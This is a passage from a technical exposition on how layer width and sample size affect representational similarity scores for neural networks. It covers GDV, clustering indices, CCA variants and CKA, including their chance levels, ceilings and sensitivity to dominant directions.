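| 1,000 | All | 0.40 | −0.35 | ~100% |

Adding noise coordinates reduces the GDV about a hundredfold, more than it reduces the silhouette. The GDV stays steady only when the new coordinates separate the classes as well as the old ones do.

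The two rows for width 10 differ only by a rotation, yet the GDV is five times larger in one. Z-scoring treats each neuron separately, so the result depends on how the class difference is spread across neurons. It also gives every neuron the same weight, however little its activation varies. If the 990 noise coordinates had a variance of 0.0001, they would barely affect the silhouette, but the GDV would still shrink to −0.0006.

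Schilling and colleagues' evidence for what they call "dimensionality invariance" does not cover this case. They turned points (x, y) into (x, y, y) and found the same GDV, but x and y separated the classes equally well in their data, so the copy added separation and noise in the original proportions. They also applied random linear maps that doubled the number of dimensions. These maps changed the GDV by about 0.01 on average, compared with an average value of −0.115, but they mix the existing coordinates and add no independent noise.

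Their experiments with trained networks are more encouraging. They compared networks with 15 hidden layers of 256 neurons each to networks whose layers narrowed from 256 neurons to 116. On three image datasets, the GDV followed nearly the same curve through the layers of both. Extra neurons in a trained layer may carry much the same class information as the rest, which would put such layers closer to the favorable case. But the widths differed by little more than a factor of two, so we can't infer from this result what would happen between widths of 384 and 4,096.

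### Agreement with known labels

External indices measure how well the groups found by a clustering algorithm match known labels. The Rand index is the share of input pairs on which the two groupings agree, meaning that both put the pair in the same group or both separate it. Its chance level depends on the number of groups. Two unrelated groupings agree on about half of all pairs when each has two equal groups, and on 82% when each has ten, because most pairs are then separated in both.

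The adjusted Rand index corrects this with the formula

(index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index),

where the expected index is the average over random groupings with the same group sizes. Unrelated groupings then score 0 on average and identical ones 1. Adjusted mutual information applies the same correction to mutual information, which measures how much knowing an input's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its label.

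Many studies still report normalized mutual information (NMI), which divides by the size of that uncertainty but does not subtract the chance level. *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) reports an NMI of 0.74 for k-means on 400 photographs of 40 people, where random clusters of ten photographs each would score about 0.41. For two equal groups of 100 documents, the chance level is below 0.01, so NMI scores from the two datasets cannot be compared. When two layers are scored on the same labels with the same cluster sizes, the chance level is the same, and correcting for it does not change which layer scores higher.

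The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance agreement, but it can still be low when a class doesn't form a single cluster. If a layer places buses and cars in two distant groups, a clustering algorithm that finds both groups will produce a result that doesn't match a single "vehicle" label. Jeon and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should check whether the labels match the clusters in the data before using the labels as a standard. A linear classifier could still separate the vehicles from everything else, so a low adjusted Rand index does not show that a layer lacks the class information.

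The correction also does not remove any errors of the clustering algorithm, which can depend on width. The usual version of k-means, Lloyd's algorithm, assigns every input to the nearest cluster center, moves each center to the average of its inputs, and repeats. Lederman and colleagues proved that with enough noise and a high enough dimension, almost every initial grouping into two clusters is already a stopping point, so the algorithm returns the grouping it started with. In their model, every coordinate helps separate the classes, so the problem itself becomes easier as the dimension grows.

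This happens because each input is included in the average that defines its cluster's center, so it pulls that center toward itself. In the worked example, suppose the algorithm has grouped every input correctly except one. At width d, with m inputs per cluster, this pull makes the wrong center closer to the misplaced input by about 2d/m in squared distance, while the separation between the classes makes it farther by about 36. The input therefore usually stays in the wrong cluster if clusters have fewer than about 57 members at width 1,000, or about 230 at width 4,096. At width 10, clusters of three are large enough to avoid the problem. Cluster size may also explain why k-means improved with dimension for Tomašev and Radovanović, who had 10,000 points in at most 300 dimensions.

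Hartigan's algorithm, another version of k-means, moves one input at a time and corrects for the input's effect on its own center. Lederman and colleagues ran Lloyd's and Hartigan's algorithms from 500 random starts on 200 newsgroup posts with 5,000 features and two topics, and kept the tightest grouping from each. Lloyd's algorithm reached an NMI of 0.27 and Hartigan's reached 0.54. Spectral clustering, which works from a graph of similarities between inputs, reached 0.52. A difference of that size between a narrow and a wide layer could easily be mistaken for a difference in what the layers represent. Running a second algorithm on both layers takes little compute and helps show whether the difference comes from the clustering.

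## CCA and other scores that ignore linear transformations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two layers without regard to how their variance is spread across directions, although that spread strongly affects distances. A direction with hardly any variance counts as much as the one with the most, so nominal width matters more for CCA than for distances.

### Canonical correlations

Suppose a researcher has recorded the activations of two layers for n inputs and subtracted each neuron's mean. Each neuron's activations then form a vector of n numbers, and the vectors from a layer of p neurons span a subspace of up to p dimensions. This subspace contains every linear combination of the neurons' activations on these inputs. Applying an invertible linear map to the layer mixes the neurons but doesn't change the subspace.

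CCA measures how closely the two subspaces line up. It first finds the pair of linear combinations of neurons, one from each layer, with the highest correlation, ρ₁. It then finds the next most correlated pair, uncorrelated with the combinations already chosen, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. In *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024), Bykhovskaya and Gorin explain that these canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. Their squares are eigenvalues of P₁P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the projection matrices onto the two subspaces.

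Researchers usually reduce the correlations to one number, in one of four ways:

- The mean correlation is the sum of the ρ divided by the width of the narrower layer.
- The mean squared correlation is the same average taken over ρ².
- Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed in *SVCCA*, first reduces each layer to its highest-variance directions, usually enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. It then takes the mean correlation.
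- Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) by Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, is a weighted mean. Each canonical direction is a vector of n values, and its weight is the sum of its absolute inner products with the neurons of one of the layers. Directions that account for more of that layer's activity count for more.

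### The chance level

The chance level of the mean squared correlation has a simple exact form. After centering, both subspaces lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. Let their dimensions be p and q, both below n − 1. A randomly oriented vector of length 1 has, on average, a share q/(n − 1) of its squared length inside a q-dimensional subspace. The sum of the squared canonical correlations adds up this share over p perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, so it averages pq/(n − 1). Dividing by the smaller of p and q gives

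chance level = max(p, q) / (n − 1).

With two layers of width 512 and 1,025 inputs, this is 0.5.

For shuffled inputs, the formula holds for any distribution of activations, because averaging P₂ over all orderings of the inputs gives q/(n − 1) times the matrix that centers the data. The formula doesn't depend on the eigenvalues of either layer, so the two layers of width 1,000 in the first section have the same chance level under CCA, even though their effective dimensions are 4 and 1,000. *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) explains that for Gaussian data, the whole distribution of the canonical correlations of unrelated layers depends only on p, q and n.

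When p + q exceeds n − 1, the two subspaces must share at least p + q − (n − 1) dimensions. At least that many canonical correlations therefore equal 1, even if the layers are unrelated. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) points out that these correlations contain no information about the true ones.

The table gives chance levels for 1,025 inputs. The mean correlations come from the Wachter distribution. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) describes how the squared correlations of independent data approach this distribution as the matrices grow.

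| Widths | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Correlations equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0 of 100 |
| 384 and 384 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0 of 384 |
| 512 and 512 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 of 512 |
| 384 and 768 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 128 of 384 |
| 768 and 768 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 512 of 768 |
| 1,024 or more and any | 1 | 1 | All |

For a given number of inputs, the chance level of the mean squared correlation depends only on the width of the wider layer. If a layer of width 384 is compared with layers from increasingly wide models, the score will therefore rise even if none of those layers is related to the first. Keeping the chance level below 0.05 at a width of 4,096 requires about 82,000 inputs.

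PWCCA does not lower the chance level. In unrelated Gaussian data, the canonical directions are oriented at random within each layer's subspace, so their weights are unrelated to their correlations. The weighted mean therefore has the same expected value as the ordinary mean, for example 0.64 for two layers of width 512.

A real relation between two layers can also be hard to detect against this background. *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2017) finds that when two layers share a single signal and are otherwise unrelated, the largest sample correlation stands out from the rest only if the true correlation is above a threshold. For two layers of width p and n inputs, the squared threshold is about p/(n − 1 − p). With 1,025 inputs, the true correlation has to exceed about 0.33 at width 100, while at width 512 the threshold reaches 1, so no correlation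 below 1 stands out.

Dividing by the smaller width also allows layers of different widths to score 1. If a layer of width 384 lies within the subspace of a layer of width 4,096, all 384 correlations are 1 and so is the score, although the wider layer has 3,712 directions that the narrower one lacks. Dividing the sum of squares by √(pq) instead gives the CKA of the two layers after rescaling all their directions to equal variance. The same pair then scores 0.31, the maximum for these widths. Both choices are valid, but the first measures whether one layer contains the other and the second measures whether they are the same.

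### When the width reaches the sample size

At widths of n − 1 or more, CCA gives every pair a score of 1. Kornblith and colleagues proved that other scores with the same invariance also fail to distinguish wide representations of full rank. If a score s does not change under an invertible linear map of its first argument, and X and Y are n × d matrices of rank n (so d ≥ n), then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every representation Z.

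The proof takes four steps:

1. The n rows of X are linearly independent, so we can add d − n more rows to get an invertible d × d matrix X′.
2. In the same way, extend Y to an invertible matrix Y′.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
4. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y. Hence s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

When a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a linear map can move the inputs to any other set of linearly independent positions. This holds even if X comes from a trained network and Y from a random number generator. Centering the data means the last row is determined by the others, so the same argument then works for d ≥ n − 1.

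Summarizing the canonical correlations in another way doesn't help, as long as the summary keeps the invariance. Comparing the score with its value on shuffled inputs doesn't help either, because shuffling leaves the rank unchanged and the shuffled pairs get the same score. The theorem doesn't cover PWCCA, because its weights depend on the scale of the neurons, but at these widths the canonical correlations are all 1, so their weighted average is also 1.

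The theorem does not apply when there are more inputs than directions. Collecting that many inputs is often feasible for language models, because every token can serve as one. When Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens from translation models, CCA usually matched the corresponding layers of two separately trained networks, which it had failed to do for convolutional networks.

The theorem also doesn't rule out scores that give up some of the invariance, as regularized ones do. Held-out evaluation can give it up too, though less obviously. A researcher can fit the canonical directions on some inputs and measure their correlations on others, so that unrelated layers average about zero. The theorem applies to this whole procedure, with the training and test inputs together as the rows of X. If d is at least their total number, the result is either uninformative or not invariant. In practice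 it is not invariant, because infinitely many directions fit the training inputs perfectly and the software has to pick among them. It often picks the solution with the smallest weights, and the size of the weights depends on the scale of the activations.

### Cutting off or down-weighting small directions

There is good reason to give low-variance directions less influence. Raghu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When they restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, the network classified images almost as well as before. Yet the other 487 directions would account for 95% of the score in an unweighted mean.

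Morcos and colleagues compared a layer during training with the same layer at the end, and found that many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had settled. They interpreted the directions that kept changing as mostly noise. In a synthetic test with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs, they varied how many dimensions two representations shared and filled the rest with weaker, independent noise. The unweighted mean correlation fell steeply as the share of noise grew. SVCCA was more stable, and PWCCA was the most stable.

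But keeping 99% of the variance means keeping a different number of directions in each layer. If the variance of the i-th direction falls as 1/i, the cutoff keeps about 715 directions at width 768 and about 7,440 at width 8,192, even though the effective dimension rises only from 32 to 56. With 10,001 inputs, the chance level of the mean squared correlation after truncation is 0.07 for a pair of the narrower layers and 0.74 for a pair of the wider ones. If the variance falls as 1/i², the cutoff keeps 56 directions at the smaller width and 60 at the larger, and the effect of width nearly disappears. A researcher has to look at the eigenvalues to tell which case applies.

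The number of directions SVCCA keeps can also change abruptly. In the layer with one variance of 1,000 and 999 variances of 1, it keeps 981 directions. Multiplying the activations along the largest direction by 10 raises that direction's variance to 100,000, which exceeds the threshold on its own, so SVCCA then compares a single direction. This rescaling is an invertible linear map, so SVCCA does not have the invariance of CCA. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) states more generally that a linear map can change which subspace the truncation retains.

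The 99% threshold can also be defined in more than one way. The appendix of Raghu and colleagues' paper applies it to the sum of the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. In the example where the variances fall as 1/i, this keeps about 750 directions at width 768, compared with 715 when the threshold applies to the sum of the variances.

Raghu and colleagues motivate truncation with three representations. A has 50 dimensions, and B and C have 200 each. In both B and C, 50 dimensions match A exactly, and the other 150 are noise in B but useful directions in C. The canonical correlations of A with B and of A with C are the same. Truncation can reduce B to 50 directions while leaving C with 200, so the number of directions kept can distinguish them. Their summary score is still 1 for both comparisons, because it divides by the smaller number of directions,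 which is 50 in each. SVCCA results are therefore easier to interpret when reported with the number of directions kept in each layer.

Keeping a fixed number of directions gives every comparison the same chance level. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* uses the top ten, which gives a chance level of 10/(n − 1). But if the variance of the i-th direction is proportional to 1/i, ten directions explain 41% of the variance at width 768 and 31% at width 8,192, so the score covers less of the wider layer.

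Some published trends with model size were measured using these scores. Morcos and colleagues reported that wider networks learn more similar representations. They compared random subsets of 128 filters at every width, so the chance level cannot explain the trend. Gröger and colleagues found that SVCCA increased with language model size, but the increase disappeared when they corrected for chance.

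### Whether a score should ignore linear maps

The argument for ignoring invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo any of them. Two networks can therefore compute the same function even if their last hidden layers differ by such a map. A score sensitive to this difference measures something that has no effect on the outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) uses the mean canonical correlation, which is unchanged by these maps.

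As empirical support, Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on correctly labeled images and five on images with random labels, which a network can only memorize. PWCCA showed that the later layers were more alike within the first group than within the second, whereas cosine and Euclidean distance did not reveal the difference. Neither distance ignores rotations when applied directly to the activations of two networks, so the result shows that a score should ignore rotations but gives little evidence about whether it should also ignore stretching.

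The argument also assumes that the next layer can apply any linear map. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) gives the example of shuffling the pixels of an image or of a convolutional layer's grid. CCA and CKA ignore the shuffle because it only reorders coordinates, but it destroys the spatial structure that a convolution relies on. By contrast, removing useless coordinates is not invertible but may do no harm.

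The main objection to these scores is that linear transformations can make information harder for the next layer to use. Suppose one direction in a layer has a standard deviation of 1 and another 0.01. To use both equally, the next layer needs weights 100 times larger for the second. Gradient descent learns such weights slowly, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages them. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 enters between the layers, it barely affects the first direction but is as large as the signal in the second. CCA treats the two directions as equally important, so it gives the same score to networks that agree only in their largest directions and to networks that agree only in their smallest.

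Batch normalization rescales each neuron and, apart from a shift, is an invertible linear map. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) doubt that a score should ignore it, because it changes how a network behaves. Similarly, Kornblith and colleagues found that attention layers and feed-forward layers in translation models scale their features differently. This pattern recurred in networks trained from different random initial weights, and CKA detected it, but CCA could not.

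### Regularized CCA

A researcher does not have to choose between counting all directions equally and weighting them by variance. Regularized CCA, also known as canonical ridge, adds a constant κ to the variance of every direction before equalizing them. In the sum of squared correlations, a direction with variance λ then gets the weight

λ / (λ + κ).

Directions with variances far above κ count almost fully, and those far below it count roughly in proportion to their variance. With κ = 0 in both layers, the score is ordinary CCA. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with a suitable normalization, the score approaches linear CKA as κ grows in both layers. If κ grows in one layer and stays at zero in the other, the score, with a different normalization, approaches the share of the first layer's variance that a linear regression on the second explains.

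For the layer with one variance of 1,000 and 999 variances of 1, the weights change as follows.

| κ | Weight of the large direction | Weight of each small direction | Participation ratio of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.0099 | 126 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.0010 | 9 |
| Very large | Proportional to variance | Proportional to variance | 4 |

With the CKA normalization, the chance level for two unrelated layers of this kind is the last column divided by n − 1, provided the weights are computed from the sample variances. Regularization therefore shifts the chance level from depending on width to depending on effective dimension, and κ controls how far it shifts.

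Any κ above zero removes linear invariance, so the theorem no longer applies and the score can distinguish layers wider than the sample. However, κ is measured in units of variance, so the same value can regularize one layer heavily and another hardly at all if their activations differ in scale. A comparison across layers should therefore set κ relative to each layer's average variance or a similar quantity. Kornblith and colleagues advise against the method for exploratory work. Choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and makes the result depend on the sample size, and a κ that predicts new inputs well need not correspond to any clear notion of similarity.

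## CKA: chance level, ceiling and sensitivity to dominant directions

Linear CKA weights each direction of a layer by its variance, so the many weak directions that make up much of a CCA score hardly affect CKA. Its chance level therefore depends on effective dimension rather than width. This weighting also lets one strong direction, or a few unusual inputs, determine almost the entire score.

### From covariances to CKA

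Let X and Y be the representations of the same n inputs in two layers, with each neuron's mean subtracted. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) with plain inner products adds up the squared covariances between every neuron of one layer and every neuron of the other:

HSIC(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (n − 1)²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The same number can be computed from the centered Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ as tr(KL) / (n − 1)², where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With plain inner products it only detects linear relations, and some nonlinear kernels remove this limitation.

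HSIC grows when the activations are multiplied by a constant. CKA divides this out:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y)).

CKA lies between 0 and 1. As Kornblith and colleagues note, linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since 1976.

It helps to write CKA in terms of principal components, as Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, did:

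CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / √(Σλᵢ² · Σμⱼ²).

Here λᵢ and μⱼ are the eigenvalues of K and L. They are proportional to the variances along the principal components of the two layers. The vector uᵢ lists where each of the n inputs falls along component i of the first layer, scaled to length 1, and vⱼ is the equivalent vector for component j of the second. CKA weights each squared overlap between uᵢ and vⱼ in proportion to the product of the variances along those two components.

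### The chance level

To find the average CKA of two layers whose inputs have been paired at random, shuffle the rows of Y in every possible way:

1. A shuffle reorders the rows and columns of L together. Averaged over all shuffles, every diagonal entry of L becomes the same, and so does every off-diagonal entry. Since the rows of a centered matrix sum to zero, the average must be tr(L)/(n − 1) times the centering matrix, the matrix that subtracts the mean.
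2. The average of tr(KL) is therefore tr(K) · tr(L) / (n − 1).
3. The denominator of CKA does not change, because shuffling leaves the eigenvalues of L as they were.

Dividing the average by the denominator gives

chance level = √(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1),

where PR_A and PR_B are the participation ratios of the two layers. Shi and colleagues prove this formula and point out that it was already known for the RV coefficient. It is exact for any data. However, the participation ratios have to be the ordinary ones, computed from the same n inputs. Putting in values corrected for sample size would give the wrong chance level.

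For Gaussian noise with equal variances, the ordinary participation ratio is about nd/(n + d), so two unrelated layers of width d have a chance level of about d/(d + n). Murphy and colleagues use an approximation from earlier work on the RV coefficient, which gives nearly the same value, d/(d + n + 1). The table applies these results to pairs of unrelated Gaussian layers with 1,024 inputs.

| Variances in both layers | Width | Effective dimension | Chance level of CKA |
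|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 768 | 768 | 0.43 |
| All equal | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| All equal | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.89 |
| Falling as 1/i | 768 | 32 | 0.03 |
| Falling as 1/i | 8,192 | 56 | 0.05 |
| One of 1,000 and 999 of 1 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.004 |

Width has a large effect on the chance level in the first three rows and very little in the next two. Chance correlations occur along every direction, but CKA multiplies each one by the variances involved, so when most of the variance lies along a few directions, only those few can produce a large accidental match. The width confounder that Gröger and colleagues describe is therefore severe for layers with flat spectra and mild for layers whose variance falls off quickly. A wide layer can even have a lower chance level than a narrow one.

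The two layers contribute to the formula separately, so the chance level approaches 1 only if both have an effective dimension far above n. Murphy and colleagues kept one random matrix at 1,024 × 1,024 and varied the other from 10 to 250,000 columns. The formula gives an approximate chance level of 0.07 at 10 columns and 0.71 at 250,000, and more columns would hardly raise it.

They also compared recordings of human brain activity with the layers of two image networks. CKA increased from early to late layers, even when they shuffled the recordings. With magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal. With functional MRI, the unshuffled scores were slightly higher. Without the shuffled scores, a reader might have concluded that later layers resemble the brain more closely.

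*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compares the activations of the language model DeepSeek-V3 on English sentences and their Italian translations. When the activations of the last 20 tokens were joined into one vector, CKA was very high in the first layers, whereas neighbor overlap and a third measure indicated little similarity there. A raised chance level may explain the high CKA, because joining 20 tokens makes the vectors 20 times longer. However, the effective dimension might not increase as much, and a few dominant directions could produce the same pattern. Scores on shuffled sentences would help to distinguish the two explanations.

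The chance level also changes the scores of layers that really are related. Suppose two Gaussian layers have the same effective dimension and would have a CKA of c with unlimited data. On a finite sample, their average score is then approximately

chance level + (1 − chance level) · c.

With 1,024 inputs, c = 0.5 and width 768, the score is about 0.52 if the variances fall as 1/i and 0.71 if they are all equal. With equal variances at width 8,192, it is 0.94. Scores in that case range only from 0.89 for unrelated representations to 1 for identical ones.

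The chance level of CKA falls with more inputs and can rise with more neurons. For unrelated noise of equal variance, CKA goes to 0 if the number of inputs goes to infinity first and to 1 if the number of neurons does. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) note that the order of these limits matters for CKA in general. They also prove that no estimator of CKA is completely unbiased, although debiased CKA brings the chance level to zero.

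### The ceiling

Even with unlimited data, the highest score a pair can reach may be well below 1. In the formula with principal components, the squared overlaps in each row and each column add up to at most 1. Each component therefore has a limited amount of overlap to distribute, and the sum is largest when the strongest component of one layer coincides with the strongest of the other, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on. This gives

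CKA ≤ Σλᵢμᵢ / √(Σλᵢ² · Σμᵢ²),

with both sets of eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest. The right-hand side is the cosine between the two spectra, treated as vectors.

Suppose one layer has 64 directions of equal variance and the other has 256. The numerator is at most 64 and the denominator is √64 · √256 = 128, so CKA cannot exceed 0.5. It is 0.5 even when the larger layer contains an exact copy of the smaller one plus 192 further directions, although a linear regression could then recover the smaller layer perfectly from the larger one.

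As with the two ways of normalizing CCA, the right score depends on what a researcher wants to know. A CKA of 0.5 shows how similarly the two layers arrange the inputs, but not whether the larger layer has kept what the smaller one represents.

Different widths do not always produce a low ceiling. If the variances fall as 1/i in both layers, the ceiling for widths 768 and 8,192 is above 0.999. If they fall as 1/i in one layer and as 1/i² in the other, it is still about 0.90 at width 1,000. Low ceilings arise when one spectrum is much flatter than the other. If one of the two layers has r equal variances, and the other has no more than r directions, the ceiling is

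√(effective dimension of the other layer / r).

This gives the value of 0.06 for the two layers of width 1,000 described in the first section. Equal effective dimensions don't guarantee a high ceiling. The layer with one variance of 1,000 and 999 variances of 1 has an effective dimension of 4, as does a layer with four equal variances, but the ceiling for the pair is only 0.50.

Adding noise to a copy of a layer can lower the ceiling in the same way. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares a k-dimensional representation with one that contains the same signal plus strong noise in a very large number of directions. Their CKA is at most of order √(k/n), where n is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.1 or less, even though both representations fully contain the signal. The noise makes the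 noisy representation's Gram matrix nearly proportional to the centering matrix, which does not change when the inputs are shuffled. The score therefore hardly depends on how the inputs are paired, and the chance level is close to the ceiling.

The ceiling applies to the population of inputs, and a score from a small sample can exceed it. In the example with 64 and 256 directions, the larger layer contains the smaller one exactly, and the score with unlimited data is 0.5. For Gaussian data, the raw CKA is about 0.54 with 1,024 inputs and 0.74 with 100. A researcher could compute the ceiling from the eigenvalues and report it next to the score. For layers with a high effective dimension, this requires many inputs because small samples also distort the eigenvalues.

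Dividing the score by its ceiling would make the maximum score 1 for every pair, but it would also hide the difference in how the layers distribute their variance. Sensitivity to that difference is one reason to choose CKA over CCA.

### Dominant directions and the block structure

Because CKA multiplies variances, a direction with ten times the variance of another has up to a hundred times its influence. Suppose two layers each have one direction with variance 1,000 and 999 directions with variance 1. If they share the large direction and are unrelated in all the others, their CKA with unlimited data is 1,000,000 / 1,000,999, or 0.999, although about half the variance in each layer has no counterpart in the other. If they share the 999 small directions and are unrelated in the large one, their CKA is 0.001.

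This happens in real networks, and more often in wide ones. Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNets of different widths and depths, mostly on CIFAR-10, and plotted the CKA between all pairs of layers in each network as a heatmap. In wide or deep networks, the heatmap had a large square where many consecutive layers were all very similar to each other. They called this square the block structure. They used an unbiased estimator of HSIC, so a raised chance level cannot explain the similarity.

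In the block of highly similar layers, the first principal component explained most of the variance and was nearly the same in every layer. Removing it from the activations made the block almost vanish from the CKA heatmap. The block depended on the size of the network relative to its training data, because narrower networks developed one when trained on fewer images. Deleting some layers inside the block caused little loss of accuracy. The high similarity therefore indicated real redundancy in some cases, even though it reflected mainly one direction.

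*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the dominant component to a small number of images, whose values along it were orders of magnitude above the median. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but different random initial weights. Solid-color images activated the layers even more strongly.

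Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest values removed the block in all three training runs of a deep ResNet, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. The blocks of two separately trained networks did not resemble each other because each network had its own dominant images.

A dominant component lowers a layer's effective dimension, so even a wide layer with block structure can have a chance level close to zero. Its similarity to neighboring layers is real, but it reflects how the layers respond to a few images. Its CKA ceiling with a narrow layer that lacks such a component may be low. The dominant component can therefore make a wide network seem both unusually uniform inside and unusually different from other networks. Recomputing CKA without the inputs that have the largest activations would show whether either impression depends on those inputs.

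### Translating a subset of inputs

A theorem by Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, describes the effect of dominant inputs exactly. Take a centered representation X and make a copy in which some of the inputs move a distance c in one direction, while a subset S stays where it was. If S contains a share ρ of all inputs, the linear CKA between X and the copy tends to

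ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean squared length in X) · √PR

as c grows, where PR is the participation ratio of X. The movement creates a single direction that eventually carries nearly all the variance of the copy. CKA then measures how much of the original layer's structure consists of the difference between the inputs that moved and those that stayed.

Moving a single input away from all the others has the same effect as moving all the others away from it. If that input originally has a typical length, CKA approaches √PR/(n − 1) as the distance grows. This limit is also the chance level for a layer paired with one of effective dimension 1. One sufficiently distant input can therefore reduce the CKA of two otherwise identical representations to that level. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 100, the limit is 0.001. However, the input has to be very far away, since CKA is still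 about 0.7 at roughly 30 times the typical length. Davari and colleagues also needed large distances when they moved single images in a CIFAR-10 network, but the dominant images of Nguyen and colleagues show that extreme inputs can arise from ordinary training.

A much smaller shift lowers CKA when a whole group of points moves. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighboring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. All distances within each cube stayed the same, but linear CKA between the original and shifted points quickly dropped below 0.2. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for this case. They then moved one class of images in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier still classified over 90% of the images correctly in both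 versions.

These changes don't affect the rest of the network if the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of movement, because that layer's output stays the same. Davari and colleagues retrained a network with 85.9% accuracy to keep its outputs while producing a chosen CKA heatmap. They could make all its layers look highly similar at 85.5% accuracy, or dissimilar at 85.4%. They also produced heatmaps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a carrot. In the network whose layers had been made similar, part of one class had moved away from the other images.

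They also trained ResNets of two, four and five times the normal width to reproduce the narrow network's heatmap. The structures associated with width disappeared, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. A wide network can therefore perform about as well without the heatmap typical of wide networks.

These experiments show that the function a network computes does not determine its CKA values. They are weaker evidence of how often CKA misleads in practice, because the researchers deliberately trained networks to produce the unusual heatmaps. Davari and colleagues write that many applications may never encounter such transformations, but they advise more caution with downloaded models, whose training procedure the user doesn't know.

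### The bandwidth of an RBF kernel

CKA can also use a nonlinear kernel in place of the inner product. The most common is the Gaussian or RBF kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where the bandwidth σ determines which distances count as small. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis*, describes its effect as replacing each distance with a function that rises and then levels off. An input ten times as far away as the others therefore counts no more than one five times as far away, once both are well beyond the bandwidth. This may explain why Nguyen and colleagues found weaker blocks with an RBF kernel than with a linear one in 2022. It does not protect the score from the movement of whole groups. In the experiment with two cubes, CKA with a bandwidth equal to the median distance also fell below 0.2.

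Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance in each layer, so that rescaling the activations does not change the score. This corrects for the growth of distances with width, but not for their concentration. If all distances in a layer are almost equal, the off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are also almost equal, at about exp(−1/(2s²)), where s is the bandwidth in units of the median distance. The diagonal entries are always 1, so as s becomes small and the off-diagonal entries approach 0, the matrix approaches the identity, which has the highest possible effective dimension.

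The chance-level formula holds for any centered kernel matrix. For two unrelated Gaussian layers with equal variances and 1,024 inputs, it gives approximately these values.

| Bandwidth, in median distances | Width 768 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Very large (linear CKA) | 0.43 | 0.89 |

A narrow bandwidth makes the problem of width worse. It probably also explains why moving the cubes had no effect on CKA when Davari and colleagues used a bandwidth of 0.2. At that bandwidth, with 1,000 nearly independent dimensions, the off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are around four millionths, so almost any two representations would score close to 1.

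As the bandwidth σ grows, Gaussian RBF CKA converges to linear CKA, with an error that shrinks as 1/σ². Alvarez proves this in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* using the approximation exp(−u) ≈ 1 − u for small u, which turns the kernel into 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²). Centering removes the constant 1 and the squared lengths of x and y in the squared distance, which leaves only their centered inner product divided by σ². The factor 1/σ² then cancels in CKA.

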